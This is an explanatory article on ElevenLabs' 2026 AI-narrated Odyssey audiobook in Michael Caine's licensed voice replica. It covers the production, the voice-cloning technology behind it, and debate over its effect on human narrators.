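# The ElevenLabs audiobook of the Odyssey narrated by an AI replica of Michael Caine's voice

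## The recording and how it came to be made

On 23 June 2026 the AI audio company ElevenLabs released an audiobook of Homer's *Odyssey*, the ancient Greek epic about Odysseus's long journey home from the Trojan War, narrated by an AI replica of the British actor Michael Caine's voice. Caine had licensed his voice to the company the previous autumn but did not read the poem himself. A voice replica, which newspapers mostly call a voice clone, is an AI model's reproduction of one person's voice and can speak words that person never recorded. The recording runs for 13 hours 19 minutes and is free, according to the release page for *The Odyssey* (2026) on ElevenReader, ElevenLabs' own listening app. The company has not released the audiobook anywhere else.

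An AI replica of Caine's voice narrates the story, and 20 other AI voices speak the characters. AI models also generated the music and sound effects. Alexandra Alter reported in the New York Times (*Would you let AI Michael Caine read you the ‘Odyssey’?*) that four producers made the audiobook in just over six weeks. If all four worked on nothing else, that is about 25 weeks of one person's work, or a little under two weeks for each hour of finished audio. This estimate is rough, because ElevenLabs has not said how the four divided their time or who else helped. Still, the production took much more human work than the automatic narration that ElevenReader also offers. There, the app reads a text aloud in whatever voice the listener picks, and nobody directs the result.

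ElevenLabs built its business on software that turns text into speech. Some reporters place the company in London and others in New York. Its co-founder Mati Staniszewski runs it, and investors valued it at $11 billion in early 2026. Around that time, Madeline Shue, its head of growth and publisher partnerships, spoke in Publishers Weekly of a "doubling-down on audiobooks". The company then offered authors and publishers three levels of service. At the most basic level, an author uploaded an e-book, the software converted it, and the author earned 60% of direct sales plus 20 cents for each hour streamed. At the middle level, authors used the company's tools to choose narrators and produce the audio themselves, typically for $100 to $200 a book. At the top level, ElevenLabs' staff handled the entire production.

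Audiobooks are only one part of ElevenLabs' business. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Mike Murphy, 2026) describes the company's November announcements with an emphasis on conversational agents, which Staniszewski expects every large business to need within a few years. ElevenReader, the company's consumer product, both sells and plays audiobooks. Publishers Weekly had earlier reported several thousand titles on it from independent authors and small publishers.

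Caine was 93 when the audiobook came out. He has won two Academy Awards, and his best-known films include *The Italian Job* and *Get Carter*. In October 2023 he told BBC radio that he had retired from acting, as The Star's *Michael Caine announces retirement from acting at age 90* (2023) reported. His last film was *The Great Escaper*, in which he played a war veteran who slips out of his care home to attend the D-Day commemorations in France. He had come close to stopping before, and The Australian Women's Weekly traces talk of his retirement back to 2009. He still appears in public, and attended a film festival in Jeddah in December 2025.

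A narration of this length would ordinarily take a reader days in a studio. Caine's visible part in the launch was a short statement praising the poem and the technology, which was published in two versions. Most of the press printed a version that credits ElevenReader's "cutting-edge technology". The version on ElevenLabs' own site omits that phrase and adds that it was a pleasure for him to be part of the retelling.

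### The choice of text

Homer's Greek is not under copyright, but each English translation is a separate work with its own copyright. According to TheWrap's *AI Version of Michael Caine Narrates ‘The Odyssey’ Audiobook*, ElevenLabs used the translation that William Cullen Bryant, an American poet and newspaper editor, published in the 1870s. The opening that Alter heard in the recording, which asks the Muse to tell "of that sagacious man", is Bryant's.

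Bryant's translation is in the public domain because he died in 1878 and his copyright expired long ago. Anyone may copy it, record it, cut it or set it to music without permission or payment, so ElevenLabs needed no licence for the text. It would have needed one for either of two recent translations that Alter mentions, Emily Wilson's (2017) and Daniel Mendelsohn's (2025). Mendelsohn's translation also already had an audiobook, read by Mendelsohn himself.

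Bryant's translation is in the public domain, which suited a free audiobook made in six weeks. The producers did not have to negotiate with a publisher or get a translator's approval to use the lines with a synthetic voice. The two earlier ElevenLabs books most often named as forerunners of this one, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and Sherlock Holmes, are also in the public domain. The drawback of Bryant's translation is that he wrote for Victorian readers, in diction much more formal than that of the translations most people now read first.

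The *Odyssey* also appealed because it comes from a tradition of performance. In a statement quoted by the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Malay Mail, ElevenLabs said that the poem "was never meant to be read silently". Alter notes earlier recordings by two human actors, Claire Danes and Ian McKellen. ElevenLabs calls its own version both an "adaptation" and "the full poem". Both descriptions can be accurate if the adaptation consists of adding the cast, music and sound effects, and Bryant's text is uncut.

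### Earlier books in famous voices

Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Odyssey,’ One of the World’s Oldest Stories, Gets a Modern Spin* lists two similar earlier ElevenLabs projects: *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in the voice of Judy Garland, who played Dorothy in the 1939 film, and Sherlock Holmes in the voice of Laurence Olivier. Both actors died decades ago. The comparison is fair for the voices, but ElevenLabs made the projects in quite different ways.

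In July 2024, a week after launching its reading app, ElevenLabs added replicas of the voices of four dead stars (Judy Garland, Laurence Olivier, James Dean and Burt Reynolds) under agreements with their estates. Entrepreneur covered the addition that month in *Listen to ‘The Wonderful Wizard of Oz’ Read By Dorothy Herself*. In its announcement, *Listen to your favorite books and articles voiced by Judy Garland*, the company invited users to try Baum's book with Garland's voice and Sherlock Holmes with Olivier's. A user chose a text and a voice, and the software read the text in that voice, so the Olivier precedent amounts to automatic narration. People could listen to the four voices privately in the app but could not use them to make recordings for anyone else.

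Some time after the 2024 launch, ElevenLabs commissioned a dramatised *Oz* using its replica of Garland's voice, with a full soundscape that included Kansas storms. In *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz, Reimagined in Voice*, Dustin Blank, who heads partnerships at ElevenLabs, wrote that an outside company, Treefort, led the production, direction and editing. He promised a faithful reading of Baum's original text. It is less clear how much of the book Treefort finished. ElevenReader's listing for *The Wizard of Oz – The Story Begins* (2025) describes a seven-minute audio preview, much shorter than the thirteen-hour recording in Caine's replica voice.

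After the private reading voices of 2024 and before the *Odyssey*, ElevenLabs began offering famous voices for commercial use. The Express Tribune's *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine collaborate with ElevenLabs to create AI-generated voices* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company announced agreements with Caine and with the American actor Matthew McConaughey, who was already an investor. Caine's voice went into the Iconic Marketplace (called the Iconic Voice Marketplace in some reports), where companies ask to license famous voices for their own projects. Liza Minnelli joined too, and the catalogue included replicas of dead celebrities such as Maya Angelou and the baseball player Babe Ruth. The marketplace gave ElevenLabs a reason to show what a product using a famous voice might sound like.

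Caine's replica can also read many other classics. ElevenReader's listing for *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (2026), for example, offers the whole of Baum's novel in Caine's voice "and 1,000+ voices", which is again automatic narration. The *Odyssey* differs from these because a team cast, scored and edited it.

ElevenLabs describes the *Odyssey* as the "first original audiobook by ElevenProductions", its production label. The label usually works to order for publishers and authors who bring their own books. On a page for authors, ElevenLabs presents it as a managed service in which a named producer runs the project, human editors check every line for pronunciation and delivery, and audio engineers mix the result. The company says the label has more than 500 linguists and audio professionals.

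ElevenLabs does not define "first original", but it most likely means the first audiobook the label made on the company's own initiative and under its own name. Treefort had produced the dramatised *Oz*, and the app had produced the Olivier readings on demand, so neither counts against the claim. The phrase does not mean that this was ElevenLabs' first audiobook, or its first use of a celebrity replica on a book. "First" also suggests a series, but by early December 2026, more than five months after the release, no second ElevenProductions original had come to wide notice. One added to the app without publicity could easily have been missed.

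In August 2026 Caine lent the replica to researchers at York and Southampton who want to find out how well people can tell AI speech from human speech, according to the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026).

### The film

Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey*, with Matt Damon as Odysseus and Anne Hathaway as his wife Penelope, had a US release date of 17 July 2026. The audiobook came out 24 days earlier. Alter says the timing was deliberate, because ElevenLabs executives saw interest in the poem rising and wanted to use it to show off their technology. The company probably chose the poem because of the film, too. Caine was an obvious choice of narrator because he already had a deal with ElevenLabs. If the four producers finished shortly before the release, they started in the first half of May, about six months after that deal was announced.

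The audiobook has no connection with Nolan's film, as both TheWrap and JoBlo's *An AI clone of Michael Caine will narrate The Odyssey audiobook* state, and Caine is not in the film's cast. Listeners could still reasonably have assumed that the studio was behind the recording, because it came out three weeks before the film and Caine is one of the actors most closely associated with Nolan, having appeared in *Inception* and *Interstellar*, among others. The Express Tribune's *Michael Caine’s AI-generated voice narrates new 'The Odyssey' audiobook before Nolan’s movie* (2026) said that ElevenLabs had developed the recording as a "companion piece" to the film, which is true only in the sense that someone might listen to one before watching the other.

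ElevenLabs seems to have tried the same approach once before. According to The A.V. Club's *Odysseus to face AI-generated Michael Caine in new The Odyssey audiobook*, the Garland *Oz* was released before *Wicked: For Good*, the second film of the musical set in Baum's world. But that film opened in November 2025, and ElevenReader's listing for the seven-minute preview is dated 17 December. Perhaps the company published the audio somewhere else first, or replaced an earlier listing. Either way, both productions used a famous out-of-copyright story while a Hollywood studio was spending heavily on a related film.

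Jack McDermott, who leads mobile growth and marketing at ElevenLabs, told Alter that the team had looked for a piece of content that would "show what's possible in the responsible use of AI voice featuring an iconic voice". He also talked about great storytelling and about showing authors and other creators what they could do with ElevenReader. Those authors are customers who can pay for the company's tools or its producers and sell the results in its app. The thirteen-hour *Odyssey* also serves as a sample for another group of customers, businesses that might license a voice through the Iconic Marketplace.

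The free release makes sense as a way to bring people to the ElevenReader app. ElevenLabs did not need the audiobook to earn money from listeners, and because it was exclusive to ElevenReader, anyone who wanted to hear it had to open the app. But a free book in a very famous voice, published at the height of a film campaign, cannot show whether people would pay for AI narration of an ordinary title.

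### How many people listened, and what they thought of it

Little public data exists on the audiobook's audience. ElevenReader's app listing for *The Odyssey* (2026) shows 39.4K listens. Stored copies of the listing from different dates show the same count, so it is unclear what date the figure reflects or whether the app was still updating it. The listing also doesn't define a listen, which might mean that someone finished the poem or only started it. For a book this long, those two counts could be very different.

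The same listing shows 4.1 stars from 1.3 million ratings, which the app pools from Goodreads, LibraryThing, StoryGraph and Amazon. Readers on those sites rate the *Odyssey* in all its translations and formats, and most of them had presumably never heard of ElevenLabs. The ratings outnumber the audiobook's listens by more than thirty to one. ElevenReader also pools ratings for other classics, such as *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which has 4.2 stars from about 680,000 ratings on the same four sites.

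The release page has a separate score of 5.0 from 15 ratings. This one may well refer to the recording, but 15 ratings is a tiny sample, and the page does not show who left them or how much of the thirteen hours those people had heard. People who rate a free audiobook in its first months tend to have liked the idea already.

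## How the voice replica and the full production are made

An AI model turned text into sound for every line of the recording. ElevenLabs does not publish the full design of its models, but other developers publish more about theirs, and several recent systems follow the same broad plan. *TTSonic* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them in detail, a text-to-speech system from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app Douyin. ElevenLabs' models may differ from it in any respect.

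### From text to sound

TTSonic begins with a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. The model takes in the text as words and pieces of words and predicts a string of speech tokens. Each token is a compact code for 40 milliseconds of sound and has one of 16,384 possible values. A recording as long as the *Odyssey* would need about 1.2 million tokens.

The model predicts the speech tokens one at a time. From the text y and the tokens so far, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, it estimates p(sₜ | y, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token. In training, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the network to give higher probability to the tokens found in real recordings. To generate speech, the model draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same sentence comes out slightly differently each time.

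The tokens carry the words and the prosody (the pitch, stress, pace and pauses of speech), but as little as possible of the speaker's identity. Zhang and colleagues built the tokens inside a speech recogniser, which must produce the same words whoever is speaking and so needs little of what distinguishes one voice from another. To test the separation, they took tokens from one person's speech and rendered them in another person's voice, a task the system had not been trained to do. The results resembled the target voice more closely than those of three systems built for that task, although two of the three reproduced the English words slightly more accurately.

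The system adds the speaker's voice after the language model has finished. One network reduces a reference recording to 192 numbers that describe the speaker. A second network combines those numbers with the speech tokens and gradually turns random noise into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands, 50 times a second. A vocoder then converts the chart into a waveform of 24,000 values a second that a loudspeaker can play.

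A user can also add a written instruction, such as a request for the speaker to sound tired and suspicious. The language model receives the instruction with the text, writes a short plan of the style, and then predicts speech tokens to match. If i is the instruction and g the speaker's 192 numbers, the system draws the tokens s from p(s | i, y), and the audio is F(s, g). The instruction therefore affects how the line sounds, while the voice still depends on the reference recording.

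If followed strictly, this design would give a replica Caine's timbre but not his phrasing, because the language model learned phrasing from many other speakers. CosyVoice 2, an earlier system with a similar design, partly avoids this problem. According to *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026), its language model first receives the transcript of the reference recording and the matching speech tokens, then continues in the same speaking style. How closely a replica matches a person's manner of speaking therefore depends a lot on how the developer fits the model to the voice.

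### Two ways of copying a voice

ElevenLabs offers customers a quick and a slow method of cloning a voice. The quick one, Instant Voice Cloning, leaves the model unchanged and uses the customer's sample to guide it each time it generates speech, according to ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*. ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes of clean audio and accepts as little as ten seconds. More than two or three minutes brings little improvement and can make the replica less stable.

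A short sample leaves out much of how a person speaks, and the model fills the gaps from its general training. The method therefore works less well for very unusual voices and for accents that were rare in the training data. It also works poorly when the mood changes. A replica made from calm narration may sound like a different person in an angry passage, which is a serious limitation for a thirteen-hour audiobook with many scenes of shipwreck and killing.

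With the slow method, Professional Voice Cloning, ElevenLabs fine-tunes the model, changing its internal parameters by training it further on recordings of one person. ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* gives 30 minutes of audio as the minimum and two to three hours as the ideal. Training usually takes three to six hours and can take up to a day, though another of the company's pages says it takes minutes. The company says the result is more consistent across different kinds of speech and handles emotion better.

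Fine-tuning copies faults in the recording along with the voice, including room echo, background noise, long pauses and every "um". It also copies the speaking style, so ElevenLabs advises customers to supply a single consistent style. Someone who wants a replica to narrate audiobooks should submit a recording of themselves reading a book.

ElevenLabs has not said which recordings of Caine it used, which of the two methods it applied, or which model generated the reading. Fine-tuning seems much more likely, because the company recommends it for products in which the replica represents a real person, and many recordings of Caine exist. The replica's delivery would depend on whether those recordings were film dialogue, interviews or narration, and its sound would depend on when they were made, because Caine's voice changed between the 1960s and age 90. The banner for Eleven v4, the company's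 newest model, now on the audiobook's announcement page is not evidence that v4 generated the reading, because ElevenLabs runs the same banner on unrelated pages.

Before fine-tuning starts, the customer has to pass a check meant to stop people from copying others' voices without consent. The customer reads set lines aloud, and the software tests whether this live voice matches the uploaded samples. Customers may make a fine-tuned replica only of their own voice. If a friend agrees to be copied, the friend has to create the replica in their own account and then share it.

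ElevenLabs acknowledges that the check can show that the person asking for the replica was present and took part, but cannot guarantee that the uploaded recording is of that person. The rules for the quick method are also a little unclear. ElevenLabs says it requires consent and verification before cloning, but its editing guide describes customers verifying an instant replica only when they export a book to one of its distribution partners.

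Caine could have completed this check, unlike dead actors such as Judy Garland. The company has not said whether he did, or whether it has a separate procedure for the famous voices it licenses.

### One passage through production

A short scene from Book V of the *Odyssey*, for example, needs Caine's replica as narrator and two supporting voices. In the scene, the nymph Calypso, who has kept Odysseus on her island for years, tells him he may go home. He suspects a trick and refuses to leave unless she swears she means him no harm, so she smiles and swears it.

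ElevenLabs has not published an account of the sessions for this audiobook. Its current guides, *Audiobooks* and *ElevenCreative Studio*, explain how customers make such a recording, but some of the tools they describe may be newer than the June release.

The producer uploads the text, and the software divides it into chapters, looks for speaking characters, and assigns each paragraph to one of them or to the narrator. ElevenLabs warns that the software can miss minor or unnamed characters, so a person has to check its list of characters. Where a "he said" interrupts one of Odysseus's speeches, the producer can select those words and assign them to the narrator.

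Books IX to XII are harder to cast because Odysseus himself tells his hosts about the Cyclops, Circe and the Sirens. Caine's replica could keep narrating, or the voice cast as Odysseus could take over for all four books. Software can identify the speaker, but the producer still has to choose who narrates and whether the Cyclops has his own voice within Odysseus's story.

To cast each character, the software proposes voices that fit the age, gender and tone the text suggests. The producer can hear each candidate read that character's own lines, which is a better test than a stock demonstration, and can also search a library of more than 10,000 voices. Homer gives speeches to many more than 20 characters, so either some of the 20 supporting voices play several parts or Caine's replica speaks the smaller ones. Changing a character's voice deletes all the audio already made for that character,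 so it is best to settle the cast early.

The software also lists unusual words that may need a pronunciation rule. Most models can probably pronounce "Calypso" but may mispronounce the name of her island, Ogygia. The producer can type a respelling, such as "oh-JIJ-ee-uh", and play the whole sentence to check it. Customers can also write rules in phonetic notation, but only for certain English models. English speakers do not all pronounce Greek names alike, so someone has to choose one pronunciation of each for the whole cast. In verse, an extra syllable in a name also spoils the rhythm of the line.

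**Generating takes.** The model then generates speech one paragraph at a time. A "stability" setting controls how much the results vary. Lowering it makes the readings livelier, though some come out odd or rushed, and raising it makes them more consistent but can make them monotonous. Many users leave it near the middle. A producer might lower it for Calypso, generate her oath five times and keep the take in which she sounds amused, but raise it for the narrator, whose voice has to stay consistent for thirteen hours. The software stores every take, and the producer can lock the chosen one to prevent accidental changes.

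At this step, the model determines where each pause falls and which words are stressed. The producer can only accept the result, ask for another or change the directions.

Producers can guide the delivery with "Enhance text", a tool in ElevenLabs' editor that revises the text. They can also use what the company calls Actor Mode to record a sentence as it should sound, and the model reproduces that performance in the chosen voice. TTSonic can similarly take the prosody from one recording and the voice from another.

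Actor Mode copies everything about the recording, including the accent. An American producer who acted out a line for Caine's replica would make the replica sound American, so the producer would need to do a passable imitation of Caine. The timing and emphasis of the line would also come from a person other than Caine, which complicates the idea of an AI performance. ElevenLabs has not said whether its producers used Actor Mode on the *Odyssey*.

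If one sentence of Odysseus's reply sounds wrong, the producer can regenerate only that sentence. ElevenLabs advises regenerating a complete phrase or sentence rather than a single word.

**Music and effects.** The producer describes a sound in words, such as waves on a rocky shore, and the software generates versions to choose from. Speech, music and effects are on separate tracks, and the producer sets when each one starts, how loud it is and how it fades.

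According to the editing guide, exports to ElevenReader cannot include sound effects, but the *Odyssey* is on ElevenReader and has many. The team presumably mixed the audio in other software or published it in a way that isn't available to ordinary customers.

Finally, someone has to listen to the whole recording. Colleagues can leave comments at the exact moment where a problem occurs, and the producer marks each one as resolved after fixing it. ElevenLabs' advice on how much work this takes is inconsistent. In *How to make a full-cast audiobook with AI voices*, a guide on the company's site, Limebear describes the final review as a "quick editing pass", because the earlier choices should already have made the audio consistent. In its documentation, however, the company calls editorial and quality checks "essential for a polished result". For a long book, the documentation's advice is safer.

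### What goes wrong over a long text

Current text-to-speech systems are very accurate over short stretches, but long texts are much harder. On a standard English test of short clips, a speech recogniser got 1.66% of TTSonic's words wrong, compared with 2.14% for recordings of real people.

*Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Wang, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) tested three freely downloadable models on scripts from customer-service calls, running each script ten times. With the smallest model, the average share of wrong words was 2.7% for scripts under 500 words and 16.6% for scripts of 1,500 words or more. For the long scripts, the worst of the ten runs had 35.2% wrong words. Most of the increase came from the model skipping ten or more words in a row or producing twenty or more in a row that did not match the script.

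Both faults arise when the model's position in the text stops matching the speech it is generating. Wang and colleagues tracked that position and, whenever it jumped ahead or stalled, rolled the model back to an earlier point and regenerated the speech from there. This cut the share of words wrong in the worst runs on long scripts from 35.2% to 3.4%. It helped another model, VoxCPM2, only a little. That model still got 32.3% of the words wrong in its worst runs on scripts of 1,300 words or more.

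ElevenLabs made none of these models, and a commercial system may well do better. Still, the results suggest a good reason to generate a book paragraph by paragraph. ElevenLabs limits a paragraph to 5,000 characters, roughly 900 words, which would keep each piece shorter than the lengths at which the tested models failed most.

Short pieces also have a drawback, because the model may lack the context to make one follow naturally from another. *Prosodic Boundary-Aware Streaming Generation for LLM-Based TTS with Streaming Text Input* (2026) describes a system that processed long texts in a moving window. It still got most of the words right, but its similarity to the reference voice fell from 0.57 to 0.22 (1 would be a perfect match), and the prosody drifted from segment to segment. A version that also received some of the upcoming text, with phrase boundaries marked, stayed at 0.65. In the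 Calypso scene, this kind of fault might make her begin the oath brightly, as if opening a new conversation, when she is answering an accusation.

A voice can also change gradually. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) defines speaker drift as a slow, often imperceptible shift in vocal character that builds up during speech. Researchers measure it by cutting the audio into short pieces and comparing each with the reference voice. In *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026), every system drifted from the reference over long utterances, although one drifted very little. *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026) found a clear downward trend in one rival system and no visible drift in its own.

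Sudden changes of voice are easier to hear, but Wang and colleagues point out that a brief switch to another voice almost disappears when researchers average over a long clip. When they measured eight seconds at a time, the similarity score fell to 0.01 in the worst case. They also found that longer reference samples made serious failures more common. The share of runs with more than 30% of words wrong rose from 5% with samples under 15 seconds to 26% with samples of about two minutes. ElevenLabs' warning about overlong samples for its quick method fits this finding, though its models may behave differently for other reasons.

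ElevenLabs' editing software catches some of these faults. When a customer exports a whole chapter, it checks for distorted volume, a voice that no longer matches, and mispronounced, missing or extra words. If it finds a problem, it regenerates the audio up to twice.

That list doesn't include wrong stress or wrong mood, which are hard to detect automatically. If Odysseus stresses the wrong word when he demands an oath, a transcript of the line still matches the text, but a listener who follows the story will notice that he seems to be asking for something else. The person checking therefore needs to understand the scene, and Bryant's Victorian syntax makes that harder than it would be with a modern novel.

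Drift in the voice is hard to hear, even for careful listeners, because each line sounds almost exactly like the one before. A producer is more likely to hear it by playing the end of Book XXIV straight after the opening of Book I.

Uneven loudness is the easiest of these faults to repair. Voices made from different recordings can come out at different volumes, but the producer can adjust each one in the editor and even out the volume on export. Someone still has to choose the relative volumes within a scene, such as how much quieter Calypso should be than a storm at sea.

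### The other *Odyssey* on ElevenReader

ElevenReader lists another edition of Homer's *Odyssey*, dated 24 February 2026, four months before the June recording. It runs for 12 hours 45 minutes, and the listener can choose Caine's voice or any of more than 1,000 others. The narration is automatic, and ElevenLabs calls it "dynamic narration". If Caine's voice was available for this edition from the start, people could listen to the *Odyssey* in his replicated voice before the four producers began work.

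The two editions differ mainly in how much attention anyone gave the sound. According to ElevenLabs' *Create in minutes with our AI audiobook generator*, a publisher can upload an e-book for automatic narration and have it on sale in under five minutes, so the first person to hear a mistake may be a customer. The February edition seems to have gone straight from file to app. After the poem's 24 books, its contents list has a chapter of footnotes and another headed "Imprint | Disclaimer".

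The directed version of the Odyssey has a cast, so a listener can tell at once when Odysseus stops and Calypso answers. This is probably the most useful addition in Bryant's long speeches. The production also has music and sound effects, which ElevenLabs leaves out of automatic narration. Every listener hears the same fixed recording, so the producers could choose between takes, correct a name once for everybody, and publish something that critics can review.

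The June recording is 34 minutes longer, but the reason is unclear. The February listing does not name a translator, so the two recordings may use different translations. The extra time could equally come from music or a slower reading.

Both the full production and the automatic edition offer the replica of Caine's voice, so anyone with the app can roughly judge what the producers added by playing Calypso's oath in both. A proper experiment would use the same translation and not tell listeners which edition they were hearing, but nobody appears to have published one.

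ElevenLabs advertises that its tools can make an audiobook in "minutes to hours", compared with 6 to 12 weeks for traditional production. The automatic edition fits the "minutes to hours" claim. The directed *Odyssey* took about six weeks, the short end of the company's range for traditional production, although a human cast of 21 with original music would probably have needed longer than most audiobooks.

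## Four views of the recording

ElevenLabs could make thirteen hours of full-cast audio in about six weeks largely because no actor had to come to a studio. The company presents this as an achievement, and much of the criticism starts from the same fact. Narrators ask what happens to the actors who would otherwise have done the recording. Some translators and writers doubt that software can interpret a poem, whoever's voice it uses, while the translator Daniel Mendelsohn is open to the idea. Several of the critics were writing about AI narration in general, so some of their arguments apply to this recording better than others.

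### ElevenLabs and Caine

ElevenLabs' defence starts from the idea that a voice belongs to its speaker, who may rent it out, so a company that asks first and pays has behaved properly. When ElevenLabs announced the Iconic Marketplace in November 2025, Mati Staniszewski called it a breakthrough for "ethical sourcing and licensing of celebrity content". The company makes a similar case for the supporting voices, which come from a library whose contributors earn money each time someone uses their voice, according to AFP's report in Malay Mail. The A.V. Club noted that Dustin Blank, the head of partnerships, emphasised Caine's consent when he spoke to Variety about the audiobook.

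Caine gave his fullest statement in the November announcement, seven months before the audiobook. He said that ElevenLabs could "preserve and share voices — not just mine, but anyone's", and that the aim was to amplify voices rather than replace them. He added that he had spent a lifetime telling stories and that the technology would help the next generation tell theirs. In August 2026, when he lent the replica to the deepfake researchers, he spoke about protecting actors' rights and shielding the public from harmful fakes. The University of York added that he polices unauthorised uses of his name, image and likeness.

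These statements are consistent if the principle behind them is control. Someone who licenses a replica on agreed terms and pursues anyone who copies the voice without permission is exercising the same right in both cases. The talk of amplification fits the *Odyssey* less well, because the most prominent voice in this recording belongs to one of the best-known actors in the world and the storyteller died more than 2,500 years ago. Software that can read a story aloud does a lot more for a person who has a story and no means of recording it.

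ElevenLabs executives also told Alter that AI narration adds audiobooks without threatening narrators' careers, because the company uses it mostly for titles that probably would not have had an audio edition. A human reading costs about the same whether a book sells fifty copies or fifty thousand, so publishers leave many small titles unrecorded. If AI narration becomes cheap enough to cover those titles, it takes no work from narrators, because publishers would not have hired them for those books.

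The *Odyssey* is an awkward example of this because it already has many recordings. Variety's *‘The Odyssey’: Alternative Audio Versions With Ian McKellen and More* (Jazz Tangcay, 2026) lists six. McKellen reads Robert Fagles's translation in 13 hours 3 minutes, almost the same length as the AI version, and Claire Danes reads Emily Wilson's in 13 hours 32 minutes.

The company can reply that the recording demonstrates what its service could do for neglected books, even though the *Odyssey* isn't one. Madeline Shue told Variety that such work was "previously not possible" with a small team and a short timeline. Most authors could never pay for a cast of 21 voices and an original score. If four people can produce that for Homer in six weeks, they could do it for a novel that would otherwise have no audiobook.

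Blank also defends the audiobook on its merits. He told Variety, according to Dark Horizons' *AI Michael Caine Voices “Odyssey” Audiobook*, that it was "another retelling" that does the poem justice, and that Caine, a "national treasure", was the perfect narrator for it.

Jack McDermott places the audiobook in the poem's oral tradition. In ElevenLabs' release statement, he said that people have passed down such stories for centuries "through voice and written text", and that the new production builds on this by combining "human creativity and taste" with AI tools. He is right about the history, and the two translators Alter interviewed agree. Wilson explained in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Emily Wilson on Porous Boundaries and the World of Homer* that she translated the poem into a regular metre partly to give people a "vivid, rhythmical oral experience". Mendelsohn told Alter that,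 if you want to be pedantic, the real way to experience the epics is to listen to them.

The oral tradition is a good reason to put the *Odyssey* into audio, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a human voice and a synthetic one. Ancient audiences heard a performer who stood in front of them and could respond to them. Neither Danes's recording nor ElevenLabs' offers that.

Blank leaves it to audiences to judge whether AI narration gives them a worse experience. "Audiences will decide, at the end of the day," he told Alter. "No one's forcing this in our ears." This argument is strong in the case of a free recording with several human competitors, since anyone who dislikes the replica can switch to McKellen. But it assumes that listeners know when a voice is synthetic and that human readings will remain available. If publishers stopped commissioning human readings because replicas were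 cheaper, listeners would have less choice. Audiences also can't settle whether the arrangement is fair to narrators, who may lose work even if listeners enjoy the result.

### Why Caine did not read it himself

Some people initially questioned whether anyone needed the recording. Tangcay described the first reactions as "not entirely favorable" and quoted two people. One asked whether "every other easily spoken human" had been unavailable. The other said that Caine had given up acting but, as far as they knew, still had his voice and "could have done this in his PJs".

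Tangcay calls both of them readers. Neither comments on how the recording sounds, so they may not have listened to it. Two comments also can't show what listeners in general thought. People were hostile to the idea before the audiobook came out. TheWrap recalled the online outrage in 2025 when Caine and Matthew McConaughey announced their partnerships with ElevenLabs.

Still, the remark about pyjamas is fair. People usually defend a synthetic voice on the grounds that the author can't afford a narrator, or that the actor has died or can no longer speak. The reason for using one is less obvious with Caine, though his age may be enough, given the length of the poem. But ElevenLabs wanted to show what a replica could do, and a reading by Caine himself would not have shown that.

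### Professional narrators

Professional narrators have a similar worry. Edoardo Ballerini began narrating in 2007, has won awards for it and teaches a university course on it, according to the notes for the podcast episode *Edoardo Ballerini*. He told Alter that publishers will "simply license those voices for more and more projects", which would leave "fewer possibilities for everyone else". He called this a slippery slope. His argument works only if there is some reason for famous voices to spread through the market instead of staying on a few showpieces.

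The narrator Adam Verner, who has recorded 800 titles, writes in *Why AI Narrators Will Never Be Able to Tell a Real Human Story* that he is usually booked two to four months ahead. He often turns down books with short deadlines, which go to other actors, and he has often benefited from work that others turned down. He estimates that most full-time narrators can record around fifty books a year, while a replica could produce hundreds and would never have a reason to decline one. Replicas of the best-known voices would gradually take most of the work, and narrators in the middle of the profession would lose it.

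Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishers want one of ten star narrators for 2,000 books a year. Each star can record fifty, or 500 in total, so the other 1,500 go to narrators who were not the publishers' first choice. If all ten stars license replicas of their voices, those 1,500 jobs could disappear even if demand for audiobooks doesn't fall and no publisher prefers machines to people. The effect would be smaller if authors insisted on human readers or if licensing a famous voice cost more than hiring a working narrator.

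Replicas also bring in competitors who would otherwise have left the profession. Verner's example is Edward Herrmann, an actor and prolific narrator who died in 2014. His estate cloned his voice and now uses it for new titles.

Ballerini's argument does not depend on ElevenLabs having wronged Caine. It would hold even if Caine's contract were generous in every respect, because the people who lose are not parties to it. Good terms might even speed up their losses, since more stars would sign. The company's defence that it has consent therefore does not answer Ballerini's objection. He disputes instead its claim that AI narration mostly goes to books that would otherwise have had no narrator.

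Gustafsson, a speaker on an industry panel that Publishers Weekly covered, said that the audience for AI voices was still very small and that people who can choose a human narrator do so. But she said that voices cloned from very popular narrators get a lot of listens. Ballerini's fear depends on that popularity, so the fear could come true even while most people avoid anonymous synthetic voices.

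The *Odyssey* recording probably didn't take the lead role from another narrator, because Caine had retired and ElevenLabs would have had little reason to make it without the replica. It is more plausible that the other 20 voices took work from actors, because a conventional full-cast production would have hired actors for those parts. The A.V. Club remarked sarcastically that Shue's comment about small teams must be "music to the ears" of actors and producers looking for work.

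In Kang (2025), *AI Reads (and Translates) Audiobooks*, Henrietta Meire, who has narrated more than 350 audiobooks, is open to replicas, although she finds it "so weird" that people would want a computer to tell them a story. She says some narrators use pseudonyms for books they take on only because they need the money, and she wonders whether licensing a replica would let them concentrate on the jobs that excite them. Her conditions are that narrators should be able to own their replicas, license them out and fine people who steal voices.

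Verner understands the commercial appeal of a replica, which would give a popular narrator a steady income. He rejects the advice, common among his colleagues, that narrators should adapt as silent-film actors adapted to sound. He argues that those actors had to learn a new way of performing, whereas a narrator who licenses a replica has nothing new to perform. He can imagine narrators using AI for invoices, noise reduction and summaries of a book's characters, but he doesn't count replacing the narrator's voice as using a tool.

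The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association, a trade association, combines the argument about jobs with one about art. In its petition *KEEP HUMANITY IN STORYTELLING!*, which has about 6,300 signatures, it complains that technology companies promote synthetic narration for its low cost and that nobody has mentioned passing the savings on to buyers. It also demands clear labels and denies that synthetic narrations are audiobooks in the sense that listeners know.

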